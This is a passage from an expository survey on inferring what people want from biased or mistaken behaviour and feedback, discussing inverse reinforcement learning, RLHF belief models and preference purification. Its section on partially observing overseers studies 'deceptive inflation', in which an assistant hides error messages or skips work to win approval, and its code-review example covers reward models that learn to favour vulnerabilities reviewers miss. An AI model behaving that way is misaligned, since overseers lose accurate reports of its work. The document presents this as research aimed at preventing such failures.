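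*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also models errors like misspelling a word, forgetting one's keys or pressing the wrong button. In its program, a person may briefly confuse their goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, and sometimes take a step they didn't intend.

In one of their puzzles, a character in a maze wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The character uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second. People who watched this concluded that the character wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the plan would fail, and the program made the same inference. A standard model that allows only for random slips shifted towards inferring that the character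 wanted the yellow gem. It assumes that the character has worked out the whole maze, and a character who had done so and wanted the red gem would be unlikely to waste the key.

In the other puzzle, a character stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words and produces "paer". People and the program both guessed "pear". The standard model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

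The program's guesses correlated closely with people's average guesses over 16 animations of each puzzle, at 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the blocks, where 1 is perfect agreement. Alanqary and colleagues had tuned the program's settings to maximise this agreement, but it also did well under most other settings. In follow-up questions, 81% of participants spotted the mistake in a flawed maze run and 70% in a flawed spelling, but participants correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. So an observer can often infer what someone wanted without being able to say exactly what went wrong, which is encouraging for a system that has to interpret an overseer's verdicts.

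*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) continues this line of work. Its model assigns a weight to every combination of a goal and a starting situation. After each action the character takes, the model multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of that action under that combination. An observer can use the model to infer what the character believes, but it assumes that the character knows its surroundings perfectly and so is never mistaken. As it stands, the model could not represent evaluators who wrongly believe the robot is holding the ball.

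### Calibrating on a known goal

A list of biases helps only if the designer has thought of the right ones. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, took a different approach. They assumed that people act almost optimally given what they believe, and go wrong because they have a false picture of how the world responds to their actions. They then estimated that picture in two steps:

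1. The person attempts several tasks whose goals the system knows. The system searches for beliefs that would have made the person's actions nearly optimal.
2. The person attempts a task whose goal the system doesn't know. The system holds the estimated beliefs fixed and infers the goal from the actions.

A single known task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs about the buttons, because their actions would fit the belief that every button leads straight to the target. Adding targets in different places rules out that belief, since the same button can't lead to all of them. Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users on a 7-by-7 grid who were wrong about what the buttons did, so that a user might press "left" and move down. The estimated beliefs became more accurate as the number of known targets grew, and were easier to learn when the buttons were scrambled the same way across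 the whole grid.

Once the system had learned these beliefs, a standard method recovered accurate rewards from the users' misguided actions. The same method failed under the assumption that the users understood the buttons. A rival method that estimated the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step approach, roughly as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

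Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. They crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. The system found that their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. For each key press, it worked out where the player would have ended up in the slower game, then fired the thruster that came closest to that result in the real one. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

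It is hard to tell how much of this came from inferring the players' beliefs correctly, because the help also reduced the average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier for anyone. The system also inferred only where the players wanted to go next, while the test of recovering a whole reward function used simulated users.

Economists use a similar strategy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows why it needs care by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of things an observer can measure. In a world with 10 situations and two possible actions, a complete policy contains only 10 numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. The person's beliefs contain up to 200, because each of the 20 combinations of situation and action needs a probability for each of 10 next situations. So even when the reward is known, far too many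 beliefs remain possible. Reddy and colleagues got round this by adding tasks, since each new goal adds another 10 numbers. Economists usually assume instead that beliefs follow a simple formula with few unknowns.

The survey's example is work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players. It is safe to assume that a server wants to win, so the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The server's choice of direction at each score then shows how they think each direction affects their chances, if those beliefs have a reasonably simple form. If a server favours a direction that makes them lose more often, the model treats the choice as the result of a mistaken belief rather than a wish to lose.

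More often, economists assume what people believe and infer the reward. The usual assumption, *rational expectations*, is that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Applied to an overseer, it would mean the overseer makes no systematic factual mistakes, which a system can't assume.

Tasks with known goals look more promising. A developer could ask the evaluators of the robot hand to pick the clip that shows a real grasp, while a second camera recorded what happened. Their wrong choices would show how badly they misjudge depth, and the developer could use that to interpret their verdicts on tasks where nobody had told them what to look for. The developer would still be making a normative assumption about the evaluators' goal, since they might secretly be trying to pick the worst clip, but few people would worry about that. A more serious concern is that people may look harder when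 there is a right answer than when they are just saying which clip they like. It may also be difficult to find any task with an agreed goal for something like poetry.

### Learning the bias instead of naming it

Reddy and colleagues still assume that people plan well. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid that assumption by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans, whatever their biases. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out that the person always tries to do badly, so they needed a second assumption and tried two alternatives.

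In the first version, the system starts with the rewards for some tasks, and the network learns from those tasks how the person gets from rewards to actions. The system then freezes the network and adjusts its estimate of the rewards in the other tasks until the network's predictions match what the person did. The second version starts with no rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a perfectly rational simulated agent, and the system then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

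The tests used 12 simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids. One was perfectly rational and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
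|---|---|
| Learn the planning from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planning and rewards together, starting near rationality | 86.4% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Learn planning and rewards together from a random start | 2.6% |

The last row is an experimental example of the impossibility theorem. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the network with the random start inferred almost nothing about what they wanted, even though it predicted about 72% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the network that started near rationality.

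The gains from learning the bias are more modest than the table suggests, because all the methods in it planned with a neural network that was not very good at planning. For the perfectly rational person, an exact calculation that assumed rationality earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the learning methods earned about 87%. The exact calculation also beat both learning methods on all five people who were biased but not noisy. It handled noise poorly, earning less than 9% on two of the noisy people. Learning the bias was therefore useful mainly as protection against a badly wrong assumption. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that, at least for the foreseeable future, designers would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases. A better network than the one they used would presumably lose less.

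Assuming rationality worked well even for simulated people who weren't rational. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because most of them eventually reached the best square, however poor their route, and knowing the best square is nearly enough to do well. The assumption may work less well for verdicts, because evaluators who can't see depth don't eventually identify the real grasp.

### When irrationality helps

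Bias can be a source of information about preferences as well as an obstacle to learning them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a system that knows exactly how someone is irrational can sometimes learn more about their preferences than it could from a perfectly rational person.

One proof uses a simple choice. Suppose someone can take a box of chocolates, worth 1, 2 or 3 to them, or an empty box worth 0. A rational person always takes the chocolates, so an observer can't tell from their choices which of the three values is right. Someone who makes random mistakes following the Bradley–Terry formula takes the chocolates about 73% of the time if they are worth 1, 88% if they are worth 2, and 95% if they are worth 3. After a few hundred choices, an observer could tell the three apart. The difference would matter if the chocolates started to cost 2.5, because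 only a person who values them at 3 should still buy them.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the system tries to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge in much the same way whatever their weight. Among short-sighted drivers, who plan only three steps ahead, those who care most about speed go off the road to overtake. Watching the short-sighted drivers removed about half of the system's uncertainty about the weight, while watching those who plan seven steps ahead removed less than 1%. In small random worlds, all but one of the kinds of irrationality they tried were, at some strength, more informative than full rationality. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

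These people were simulated too, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inferred one against it. The benefit also requires modelling the irrationality precisely, and a wrong model can be worse than no inference.

An error in an approval signal helps reveal a preference only if it changes with what the person wants. Random slips do, because people make fewer of them when they care more about the outcome. Evaluators who can't tell a real grasp from a hovering hand can only guess, however much they care about grasping. With a perfect model of their eyesight, the system would not misread those verdicts, but it still couldn't infer a preference from them.

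### People who are still learning what they like

The methods above mostly assume that a person keeps choosing in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. For example, someone might try several kinds of film before discovering that they most enjoy thrillers. The observer sees which films they choose but not how much they enjoy them.

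What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns. In the first case, the observer knows only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. For example, the total loss might be at most 10 after 100 films and at most 100 after 10,000, so the limit on the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The observer can do nearly as well as the person by assuming that the latest choice is the best one, but may learn nothing about the other options. Someone who watches thrillers from the first night may love thrillers and hate everything else, or may like all films equally.

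Suppose instead that the person chooses noisily, picking films more often the better they seem, and that their estimates of their own enjoyment approach the truth. The observer can then convert each kind of film's share of the choices into a score, much as a reward model does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a limit on the total error of these scores. If the person learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option reasonably often, the average error shrinks towards zero. As in the chocolate example, the information comes from the inferior choices.

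This result is theoretical, with no experiments, and it assumes that the person learns how good each choice was. A film viewer learns this by watching the film, but a chatbot user who approves a recommendation for an invented book finds out it doesn't exist only if they look for it.

### What large-scale applications assume

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes Google Maps as the largest known published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off time against things like hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%. Like most of the work the paper covers, this treats people as more or less rational. This assumption is reasonable for choosing a route, which is close to the kind of case Christiano exempted from his pessimism.

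The same survey describes a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid instalments. They assumed that giving up on a story is worth exactly zero, which let them separate readers' enjoyment of one episode from their anticipation of the next. They could then estimate how readers would respond to different prices, and found that making weak episodes free and charging for gripping ones could raise revenue. The survey warns that if an assumption like this is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. A rational model also cannot represent someone like Alice, because it treats a reader who pays at every cliffhanger and regrets it as someone who wanted the next episode.

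### The assumptions each method needs

| Method | Assumptions about the person | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Joint inference of preferences, beliefs and temptation (Evans and colleagues) | Errors come from false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting or random noise | A map of the options and starting probabilities for every possible preference, belief and bias |
| Mistaken goals, plans and actions (Alanqary and colleagues) | They have one goal from a short list, plan a few steps ahead, and sometimes slip or confuse similar goals | The list of goals, the rules of the environment and a model of how people plan |
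| Estimating beliefs from known tasks (Reddy and colleagues) | They act almost optimally given their beliefs, which stay the same from task to task | Several tasks with known goals, and the true rules of the environment |
| Estimating a tennis server's beliefs (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) | They want to win, and their beliefs follow a simple formula | The formula, and a record of choices at each score |
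| Learning the planning from known rewards (Shah and colleagues) | They plan in the same way in similar tasks | Many tasks with known rewards |
| Learning the planning from a rational start (Shah and colleagues) | They plan in the same way in similar tasks and are close to rational | A simulated rational agent to train the network on |
| Exploiting a known irrationality (Chan and colleagues) | Their errors change with what they want | The exact kind and strength of the irrationality |
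| Observing someone who is still learning (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Their estimates approach the truth, and they choose better-looking options more often | The amount of noise in their choices |

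## The view that mistakes about facts can be corrected

Factual mistakes may be easier to correct than other errors because someone can check the facts. A second camera can show whether a robot is holding a ball, but no measurement can settle how much a person's craving for donuts should count. If evaluators mistake a hand hovering in front of the ball for one grasping it, a system could treat their approval as approval of a grasp. After learning from many such approvals how much the evaluators value a grasp, the system could judge what the robot actually did and give the hovering hand a low score.

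This approach makes the large normative assumption that, apart from random slips, overseers approve of an output to the extent that they believe it contains what they want. That excludes people who always vote against their own wishes and people whose verdicts are unrelated to their wishes. It also excludes any bias that doesn't work through a false belief. For example, the approach might correct the choice of a rater who picks the longer of two answers because they think it covers more, but it can't correct the choice of one who picks it out of habit.

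### Crediting the approval to what the overseer believed

Lang and Forré turned this idea into a general theory. They describe each output by its *features*, which are the properties an overseer might care about, and use three lists of numbers with one entry per feature:

- λ (lambda) gives the strength of each feature in the output as it really is.
- ε (epsilon) gives the strength the overseer believes each feature has.
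- R gives the weight the overseer puts on each feature, positive if they want it and negative if they don't.

The overseer's verdict on an output is ⟨ε, R⟩, and the output's true value to them is ⟨λ, R⟩, where the angle brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its weight in R and adding the results. R is the same for every output, while λ and ε vary. A factual mistake is a difference between ε and λ, and it affects the verdict only if the feature in question has a nonzero weight. A *belief model* specifies λ and ε for every output, along with the weights the designer considers possible.

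In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person reviews computer code. Suppose the reviewer cares about two features, whether a program is valid (it does its job) and whether it has a security vulnerability. As invented weights, let validity be worth +1 and a vulnerability −5. The system doesn't know these weights and has to work them out from the reviewer's scores for three valid programs.

| Program | What it contains, λ | What the reviewer believes, ε | Verdict | True value |
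|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a vulnerability the reviewer misses | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −4 |
| B, with a vulnerability the reviewer notices | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −4 | −4 |
| C, safe, but the reviewer thinks it has a vulnerability | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −4 | 1 |

The reviewer saw only a valid program in A and gave it +1, so validity must be worth +1. In B they saw a valid program with a vulnerability and gave it −4, so the vulnerability must be worth −5. A also has a vulnerability, which the reviewer missed, so the system can apply both weights and lower A's score from +1 to −4. It can also raise C's score from −4 to +1, because C is a valid program that the reviewer wrongly thought had a vulnerability.

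Beliefs can be partial. If the reviewer thought there was a 20% chance that A had a vulnerability, the second entry of ε would be 0.2 and the verdict would be 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.

If the reviewer compares the programs instead of scoring them, a gap of 5 means that they pick A over B about 99 times in 100 under the Bradley–Terry formula. An ordinary reward model would learn that A is much better, and training would push the system towards vulnerabilities that reviewers miss. With the belief model, the system attributes the gap to the vulnerability that the reviewer saw in B. Since A has one too, the system gives both programs the same score.

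### When the verdicts are enough

The correction depends on having a verdict on B or C, the programs in which the reviewer thought they saw a vulnerability. If the system has only the verdict on A, it learns that validity is worth +1 but learns nothing about vulnerabilities. A vulnerability weight of −5, 0 or +5 would fit that verdict equally well, and A's true value would be −4, 1 or 6. A million more verdicts on programs like A, whose vulnerabilities the reviewer misses, would not narrow this down.

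Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity* and show that it equals

Λ(ker E ∩ V).

In the formula, V is the set of weightings that the designer considers possible. E turns a weighting into the verdicts the overseer would give on all the outputs, given their beliefs. Its *kernel*, ker E, contains every weighting that would make all the verdicts zero, so adding one of these to the overseer's real weights changes none of their verdicts. Λ turns a weighting into the true values of the outputs. The ambiguity is therefore the set of changes to the true values that no amount of the overseer's feedback could reveal.

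With only program A, the kernel contains every weighting of the form (0, c), where validity has weight 0, a vulnerability has weight c, and c is any number. Applying Λ to (0, c) changes A's true value by c, so that value can be any number.

Some undetermined weights do no harm. If no program ever contains a certain kind of vulnerability, how the reviewer would judge one doesn't matter. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ambiguity contains only zero, so that the verdicts determine every true value even if they don't determine every weight. In symbols, every weighting in ker E ∩ V must also be in ker Λ.

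If V contains all weightings, completeness means that the real contents of each output can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the contents the overseer believed they saw in some outputs. For example, suppose the reviewer has never noticed a vulnerability in a valid program, but has noticed one in a program that doesn't work and gave that program −5. They saw (0, 1) in that program and (1, 0) in A. These add up to A's real contents, (1, 1), so the two verdicts add up to A's true value, 1 − 5 = −4.

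A designer can also reduce the ambiguity by making V smaller. Suppose there are two kinds of vulnerability and the reviewer can recognise only one. If the designer assumes that the reviewer minds both equally, the designer can infer how much the reviewer minds the unrecognised kind from verdicts on the other. That assumption is about the reviewer's values, and the designer cannot use the verdicts to test it.

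This matters most for AI systems whose work people can't follow. A reviewer who never recognises a vulnerability will never give a verdict on one, but they may have firm views about stolen passwords. The designer could therefore use stolen passwords as the feature instead of the flaw in the code. λ would then have to include a forecast of what the flaw leads to, which is harder to check than the code, but the weight would come from verdicts on something the reviewer understands. This trade-off is much of the approach's appeal, because people can often judge a consequence they could not have foreseen.

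A weighted sum can model the verdicts of a reviewer who minds a vulnerability in a bank's software but not the same one in a toy, if the designer makes "a vulnerability in a bank's software" a separate feature. But each extra feature adds a weight to find, so the reviewer has to have noticed more kinds of things before the model is complete.

### What checking the facts leaves out

A security scanner, a test or a more careful reviewer can establish λ by showing that program A has a vulnerability. But ε is a claim about the overseer's mind, so these checks can't establish it. A scan can show that the vulnerability was there when the overseer approved A, but not whether the overseer missed it or saw it and didn't care.

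The correct score depends on which of these happened. If the reviewer missed the vulnerability and gives vulnerabilities a weight of −5, A is worth −4 to them. If they saw it and give vulnerabilities a weight of 0, A is worth 1 and there is no mistake to correct. Both explanations predict the verdict of 1 and are consistent with everything the scanner found.

The verdict on B helps only if the system already knows what the reviewer saw in each program. Suppose the system wrongly assumes that the reviewer noticed the vulnerability in A and missed the one in B. It would then infer that validity is worth −4, since the reviewer saw only a valid program in B. It would also infer that a vulnerability is worth +5, since the reviewer saw a valid program with a vulnerability in A and gave it 1. With these values, both A and B are worth 1, and the system would learn to add vulnerabilities to its code.

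Nobody would believe this about a real reviewer, but other explanations are harder to dismiss. The reviewer may have noticed both vulnerabilities, minded neither, and marked B down for messy code. To choose between these explanations, the designer needs evidence of what the reviewer was thinking, such as a comment on B that points to the vulnerable line, or an independent test of which vulnerabilities this reviewer tends to miss.

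So the approach reduces the impossibility problem but doesn't eliminate it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, ε is part of the planner, and the scanner observes only the code. The designer doesn't need a full theory of human irrationality, and much of what they do need is ordinary psychology. Researchers can measure which flaws reviewers overlook, but they can't measure in the same way which of a person's desires are mistakes. Still, a claim that someone overlooked a flaw is a claim about that person, and if it is wrong, the system will "correct" a sincere verdict.

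### Belief models that only have to be rich enough

No designer will know exactly what an overseer believed about every output, so Lang and Forré introduce *covering*, a weaker requirement than having an exact belief model. The designer's model only has to be rich enough to contain the true one. For every weighting the overseer might have, some weighting in the designer's model must give the same verdicts and the same true values. The designer's features don't have to match the overseer's.

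For example, the reviewer may think only of "a vulnerability", while the designer's model has separate features for flaws in handling memory and flaws in handling user input. The designer's model covers the reviewer's model because it can give both features a weight of −5. A model with a single feature would not cover a reviewer who minds one kind of flaw more than the other.

Lang and Forré proved that a model which covers the true one and is also complete leads to the right values. The reasoning is short:

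1. Because the model covers the true one, it contains at least one weighting that reproduces both the overseer's verdicts and the true values.
2. The system searches for a weighting that fits the verdicts and may find a different one.
3. The difference between the two weightings has no effect on any verdict. Because the model is complete, it has no effect on any true value either.

The system therefore gets the true values right without ever finding out how the overseer thinks.

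The two conditions are in tension. Adding features makes the model more likely to cover the truth, but it also adds weights, and the verdicts may not be varied enough to determine them all. If the designer splits vulnerabilities into two kinds, for example, the reviewer must have noticed both kinds somewhere for the verdicts to determine both weights, unless the designer restricts V.

The designer's model must also represent the reviewer's mistake in some form if it is to cover the true one. Suppose the model treats the reviewer as having seen everything in program A. Then ε equals λ for that program, and every weighting gives it a true value equal to its verdict. No weighting in the model can give a verdict of 1 and a true value of −4, so the model doesn't cover the true one, however many features it has. Extra features can make up for not knowing how the reviewer categorizes things, but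 not for leaving out the fact that the reviewer missed something.

Lang and Forré propose getting a sufficiently rich set of features from *foundation models*, which are large neural networks, such as language models, trained on very broad data. These networks represent many things internally as patterns of numbers, and the hope is that the patterns include whatever people's verdicts depend on. For example, a developer could give the network the full record of an output and take its internal numbers as λ. The developer could then have the network represent the output as the overseer would understand it, and take those numbers as ε. After fitting a simple set of weights to the verdicts using ε, the developer could apply the same weights to λ to score new outputs.

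This approach is attractive because nobody has to write the list of features by hand, and language models are trained on a lot of text about what people notice and overlook. But it also makes the two conditions harder to satisfy together. If the network's patterns contain 4,000 numbers that vary independently, and any weighting is possible, completeness could require overseers to have held 4,000 independent combinations of beliefs. The network's representation of what the overseer understood also has to be accurate, and there is no obvious way to check this from the verdicts alone. A separate question is how inaccurate that representation can be before the correction does more harm than good.

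Lang and Forré left testing the proposal to future work, and no test seems to have been published yet. The closest is an earlier experiment with simulated overseers, whose beliefs the experimenters knew exactly because they had chosen them.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

That experiment comes from Lang and colleagues, who modelled how an overseer judges a software assistant from its log file alone. The overseer assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the log, then judges the log by the average value of those events, weighted by probability. An overseer who weighs the possibilities sensibly can still be wrong about a particular case.

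Lang and colleagues call the hiding of error messages *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the best possible behaviour, it makes the overseer overestimate the system more, which increases the system's approval. They call the opposite failure *overjustification*, in which the system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Their example is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going over last week's work. The advisor ends up better informed, but the student would have gained more by reviewing the work in 15 minutes and using the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next.

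Both failures can occur in one of their examples, in which an assistant has to install software. By default, the log shows errors but is empty if the installation succeeds. The assistant can also switch on a long log, which confirms success but is tedious to read, or skip the installation, which also leaves the log empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time and is worth 6 when it does, that failing or skipping is worth 0, and that having to read the long log after a success takes 1 off that value. A trusting overseer who sees an empty log thinks success is 90% likely, and a sceptical one thinks it is 10% likely.

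| What the assistant does | True average value | As it looks to the trusting overseer | As it looks to the sceptical overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Installs with the default log | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Installs with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The trusting overseer values any silent log at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Skipping the installation guarantees a silent log, while attempting it produces one only half the time, so training on their approval teaches the assistant to skip the work. The sceptical overseer values a silent log at only 0.6, so the assistant learns to produce the long log. Neither overseer's approval leads to the default installation, which is the best option for both. Lang and colleagues proved that when each course of events produces one definite observation, any departure from the best behaviour that arises this way involves deceptive inflation,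 overjustification or both.

The researchers then gave the system the overseer's beliefs. The system could then account for how strongly the trusting overseer takes a silent log as a sign of success, and treat approval of the log as approval of a probable success. In four test cases with a simulated overseer, ordinary training failed in all four, and training that took the overseer's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three. Those three included the logging example with a trusting overseer and with a sceptical one. In both, the assistant now installed the software with the default log.

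The theory explains most of this pattern. Lang and colleagues write the ambiguity as ker B ∩ im Γ. The matrix B represents the overseer's beliefs and converts the value of each course of events into the value the overseer would expect from what they observe. Γ adds up the rewards for the states in a course of events, so im Γ contains all the values that can arise as such sums. In the logging example, the overseer's choices alone leave one combination of values undetermined, but if the values changed along that combination, they would no longer be sums of state rewards. The ambiguity is therefore zero, and the system can recover the true values.

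Modelling the overseer's beliefs may not stop an assistant from hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off the error messages, so the system can learn only the average value of those two outcomes from the overseer's choices. It could conclude that success with the messages off is very good and success with them on is poor. In one of two test cases, the assistant kept hiding errors even though the system had a perfect model of the overseer's beliefs. In the other, it found the best behaviour, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

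So the method worked in both cases where the verdicts contained enough information, and in one of the two where they did not. This is good evidence for the mathematics but weak evidence about people, because the overseer was a short program that followed the assumed formula, and the system received the program's exact choice probabilities. Lang and colleagues also constructed a case in which some reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than seeking approval does, so a system that knows what the overseer believed can still do worse if it chooses carelessly among the preferences that remain.

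Lang and colleagues also thought the method would be difficult to apply to anything complicated, because a real user doesn't assign a probability to every possible state of their computer. They suggested that it would be more realistic to model what people expect about the few features they care about, which Lang and Forré's theory later did.

### Beliefs about what happens next

An overseer can see everything in a clip and still judge it by a false belief about what would happen afterwards. For example, a chess player may approve of capturing the opponent's queen only because they want to win and think the capture will lead to a win. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows that a system can sometimes separate what such an overseer wants from what they believe, without being told what the beliefs are.

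They assume that a person scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*. This is the total reward during the clip plus the further reward that the person expects after it ends:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T).

Here r is the reward for each state and action in the clip, s_T is the state in which the clip ends, and V is the person's estimate of what will follow. (This V is unrelated to Lang and Forré's set of possible weightings.) V may be badly wrong. The system fits r and V to the choices together, then keeps only r.

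In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. Suppose there are seven squares in a row, with the treasure at the right-hand end and the robot on the second square from the left. The treasure is worth 10 points and each step loses 1 point (these numbers are invented). In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right.

| What the person believes | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
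|---|---|---|---|
| The left edge is a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |
| A robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |

Both people want the treasure quickly, but they choose different clips. The usual reward model counts only the rewards within the clip, so it predicts that everyone will prefer A, which has fewer steps. Another model from earlier research, *cumulative advantage*, scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. It includes the person's expectations but assumes they are correct. If a system using this model had data showing that the left edge was a dead end, and someone chose A, it would infer that there must be something valuable on the left.

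The bootstrapped model can separate what a person wants from what they expect because the two affect the score differently. Rewards add up over the whole clip, while V depends only on where the clip ends. If two clips end on the same square and one is two steps longer, V cancels out and their scores differ by 2, whatever the person believes about the edge.

Marklund and Van Roy's main theorem needs two assumptions. The person's preferences over complete futures must follow from some reward function, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The imagined future can be arbitrarily wrong, as long as its starting point doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these conditions, some pair of r and V fits the person's choices between clips, and in any pair that fits, r correctly ranks complete futures.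 Random slips are not a problem if the person still picks the clip they prefer more than half the time and the system has enough data.

They tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who wanted a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, while the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two chose differently, but the system recovered the same reward function from each. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning slowed when the person's expectations were stronger relative to the rewards, and sped up when all the clips ended on the same square.

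This is the most encouraging result for the view that factual mistakes are a tractable special case, because the designer does not supply a list of the person's beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy suggest why learning from choices between clips may require weaker assumptions than inferring goals from actions. A clip shows outcomes as well as actions, so viewers can tell to some extent whether they are getting what they want, and their choices reflect this.

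However, the result depends on people seeing the clip correctly. The evaluators of the robot hand misread the clip, so the bootstrapped model would credit their approval to a hand hovering in front of a ball. Marklund and Van Roy don't address overseers who see only part of what happened, but they suggest combining their model with the one that Lang and colleagues built for that case. The result also depends on how people choose. If they judge each action by how far it falls short of what they wrongly think is the best one, none of the three models, including the bootstrapped one, reliably recovers what they want. The original clip experiments give some support to the idea that people look ahead, since the reward models learned to give credit for later rewards. But they would also learn this under cumulative advantage.

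### Beliefs about what the system can do

What happens after a clip ends depends on the system's skill as well as the rules of its world. Suppose one clip of a robot trying to cross a river ends at the start of a narrow beam, and another ends at a wide bridge further away. Two evaluators can want the same thing and agree about every detail of both clips, yet one may choose the beam because they think the robot has good balance, while the other chooses the bridge because they think it is clumsy.

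*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with human participants in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour people preferred. Simple interventions could change those beliefs. This is direct evidence from people, whereas the other results here rest on proofs and simulations. It supports the premise that verdicts depend on what people believe as well as what they want, but it doesn't show that a system could infer what people want from their verdicts.

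They also asked what evaluators *should* believe about the agent. In their theory, the closer the evaluators' beliefs are to an ideal set, the tighter the limit on how bad the trained system can be. In simulated experiments, it was often not best for evaluators to assume that the agent would do everything perfectly after the clip ends, even though training aims at that. One possible reason is that, in the river example, evaluators who assume perfect balance will send the robot to the beam, and a robot that never learns to balance well will keep falling in.

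An evaluator's beliefs about what a robot in training will be able to do are hard to classify as factual mistakes. Anyone can check whether a program has a vulnerability on the day of the review, but the robot's evaluator is partly making a prediction, and training on their verdicts helps determine what the robot learns to do. For a belief model, λ would have to describe how well the finished robot crosses the river, which nobody can check when the evaluator makes the choice.

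## The view that there is no fixed preference behind the approval

The three views so far differ on whether a system can find out what an overseer wants. According to the fourth view, all three rest on the doubtful premise that the overseer has a settled preference underneath the mistakes. This objection applies most clearly to methods that model biases and factual mistakes. Lang and Forré, for example, describe each overseer by a list of weights that stays the same from one output to the next. Such a list may not exist if people work out what they want only when asked, and their answers depend on how the question is worded.

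A 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler shows the problem. They offered one group of students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave another group the mug first, then asked whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. They assigned students to the groups at random, and both groups faced the same decision, whether to leave with a mug or with the money. But the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The usual explanation is that the sellers were thinking about losing a mug and the choosers about gaining one, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

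Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that this gap looks irrational, because being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much. But they point out that we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. A system meant to remove the students' bias would therefore have no basis for choosing which price to change.

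### The rational agent inside the shell

Many economists have responded to results like this with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*. They treat choices that break the rules of rational choice as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Thaler and Cass Sunstein use this approach in their work on "nudges", which are changes to how options are presented. They count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

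According to Infante and colleagues, this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it bad information, makes errors in its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. In the terms of the impossibility theorem, the inner agent has the reward function and the shell causes the planner's errors.

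They find no psychological basis for the inner agent. Psychologists explain errors by describing how people think, but proponents of purification don't describe how the inner agent reasons and simply assume that its reasoning produces consistent preferences. Some economists might identify the agent with "System 2", the psychologists' term for slow, reflective thinking, as opposed to the fast, automatic thinking of "System 1". But System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 gets stuck, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

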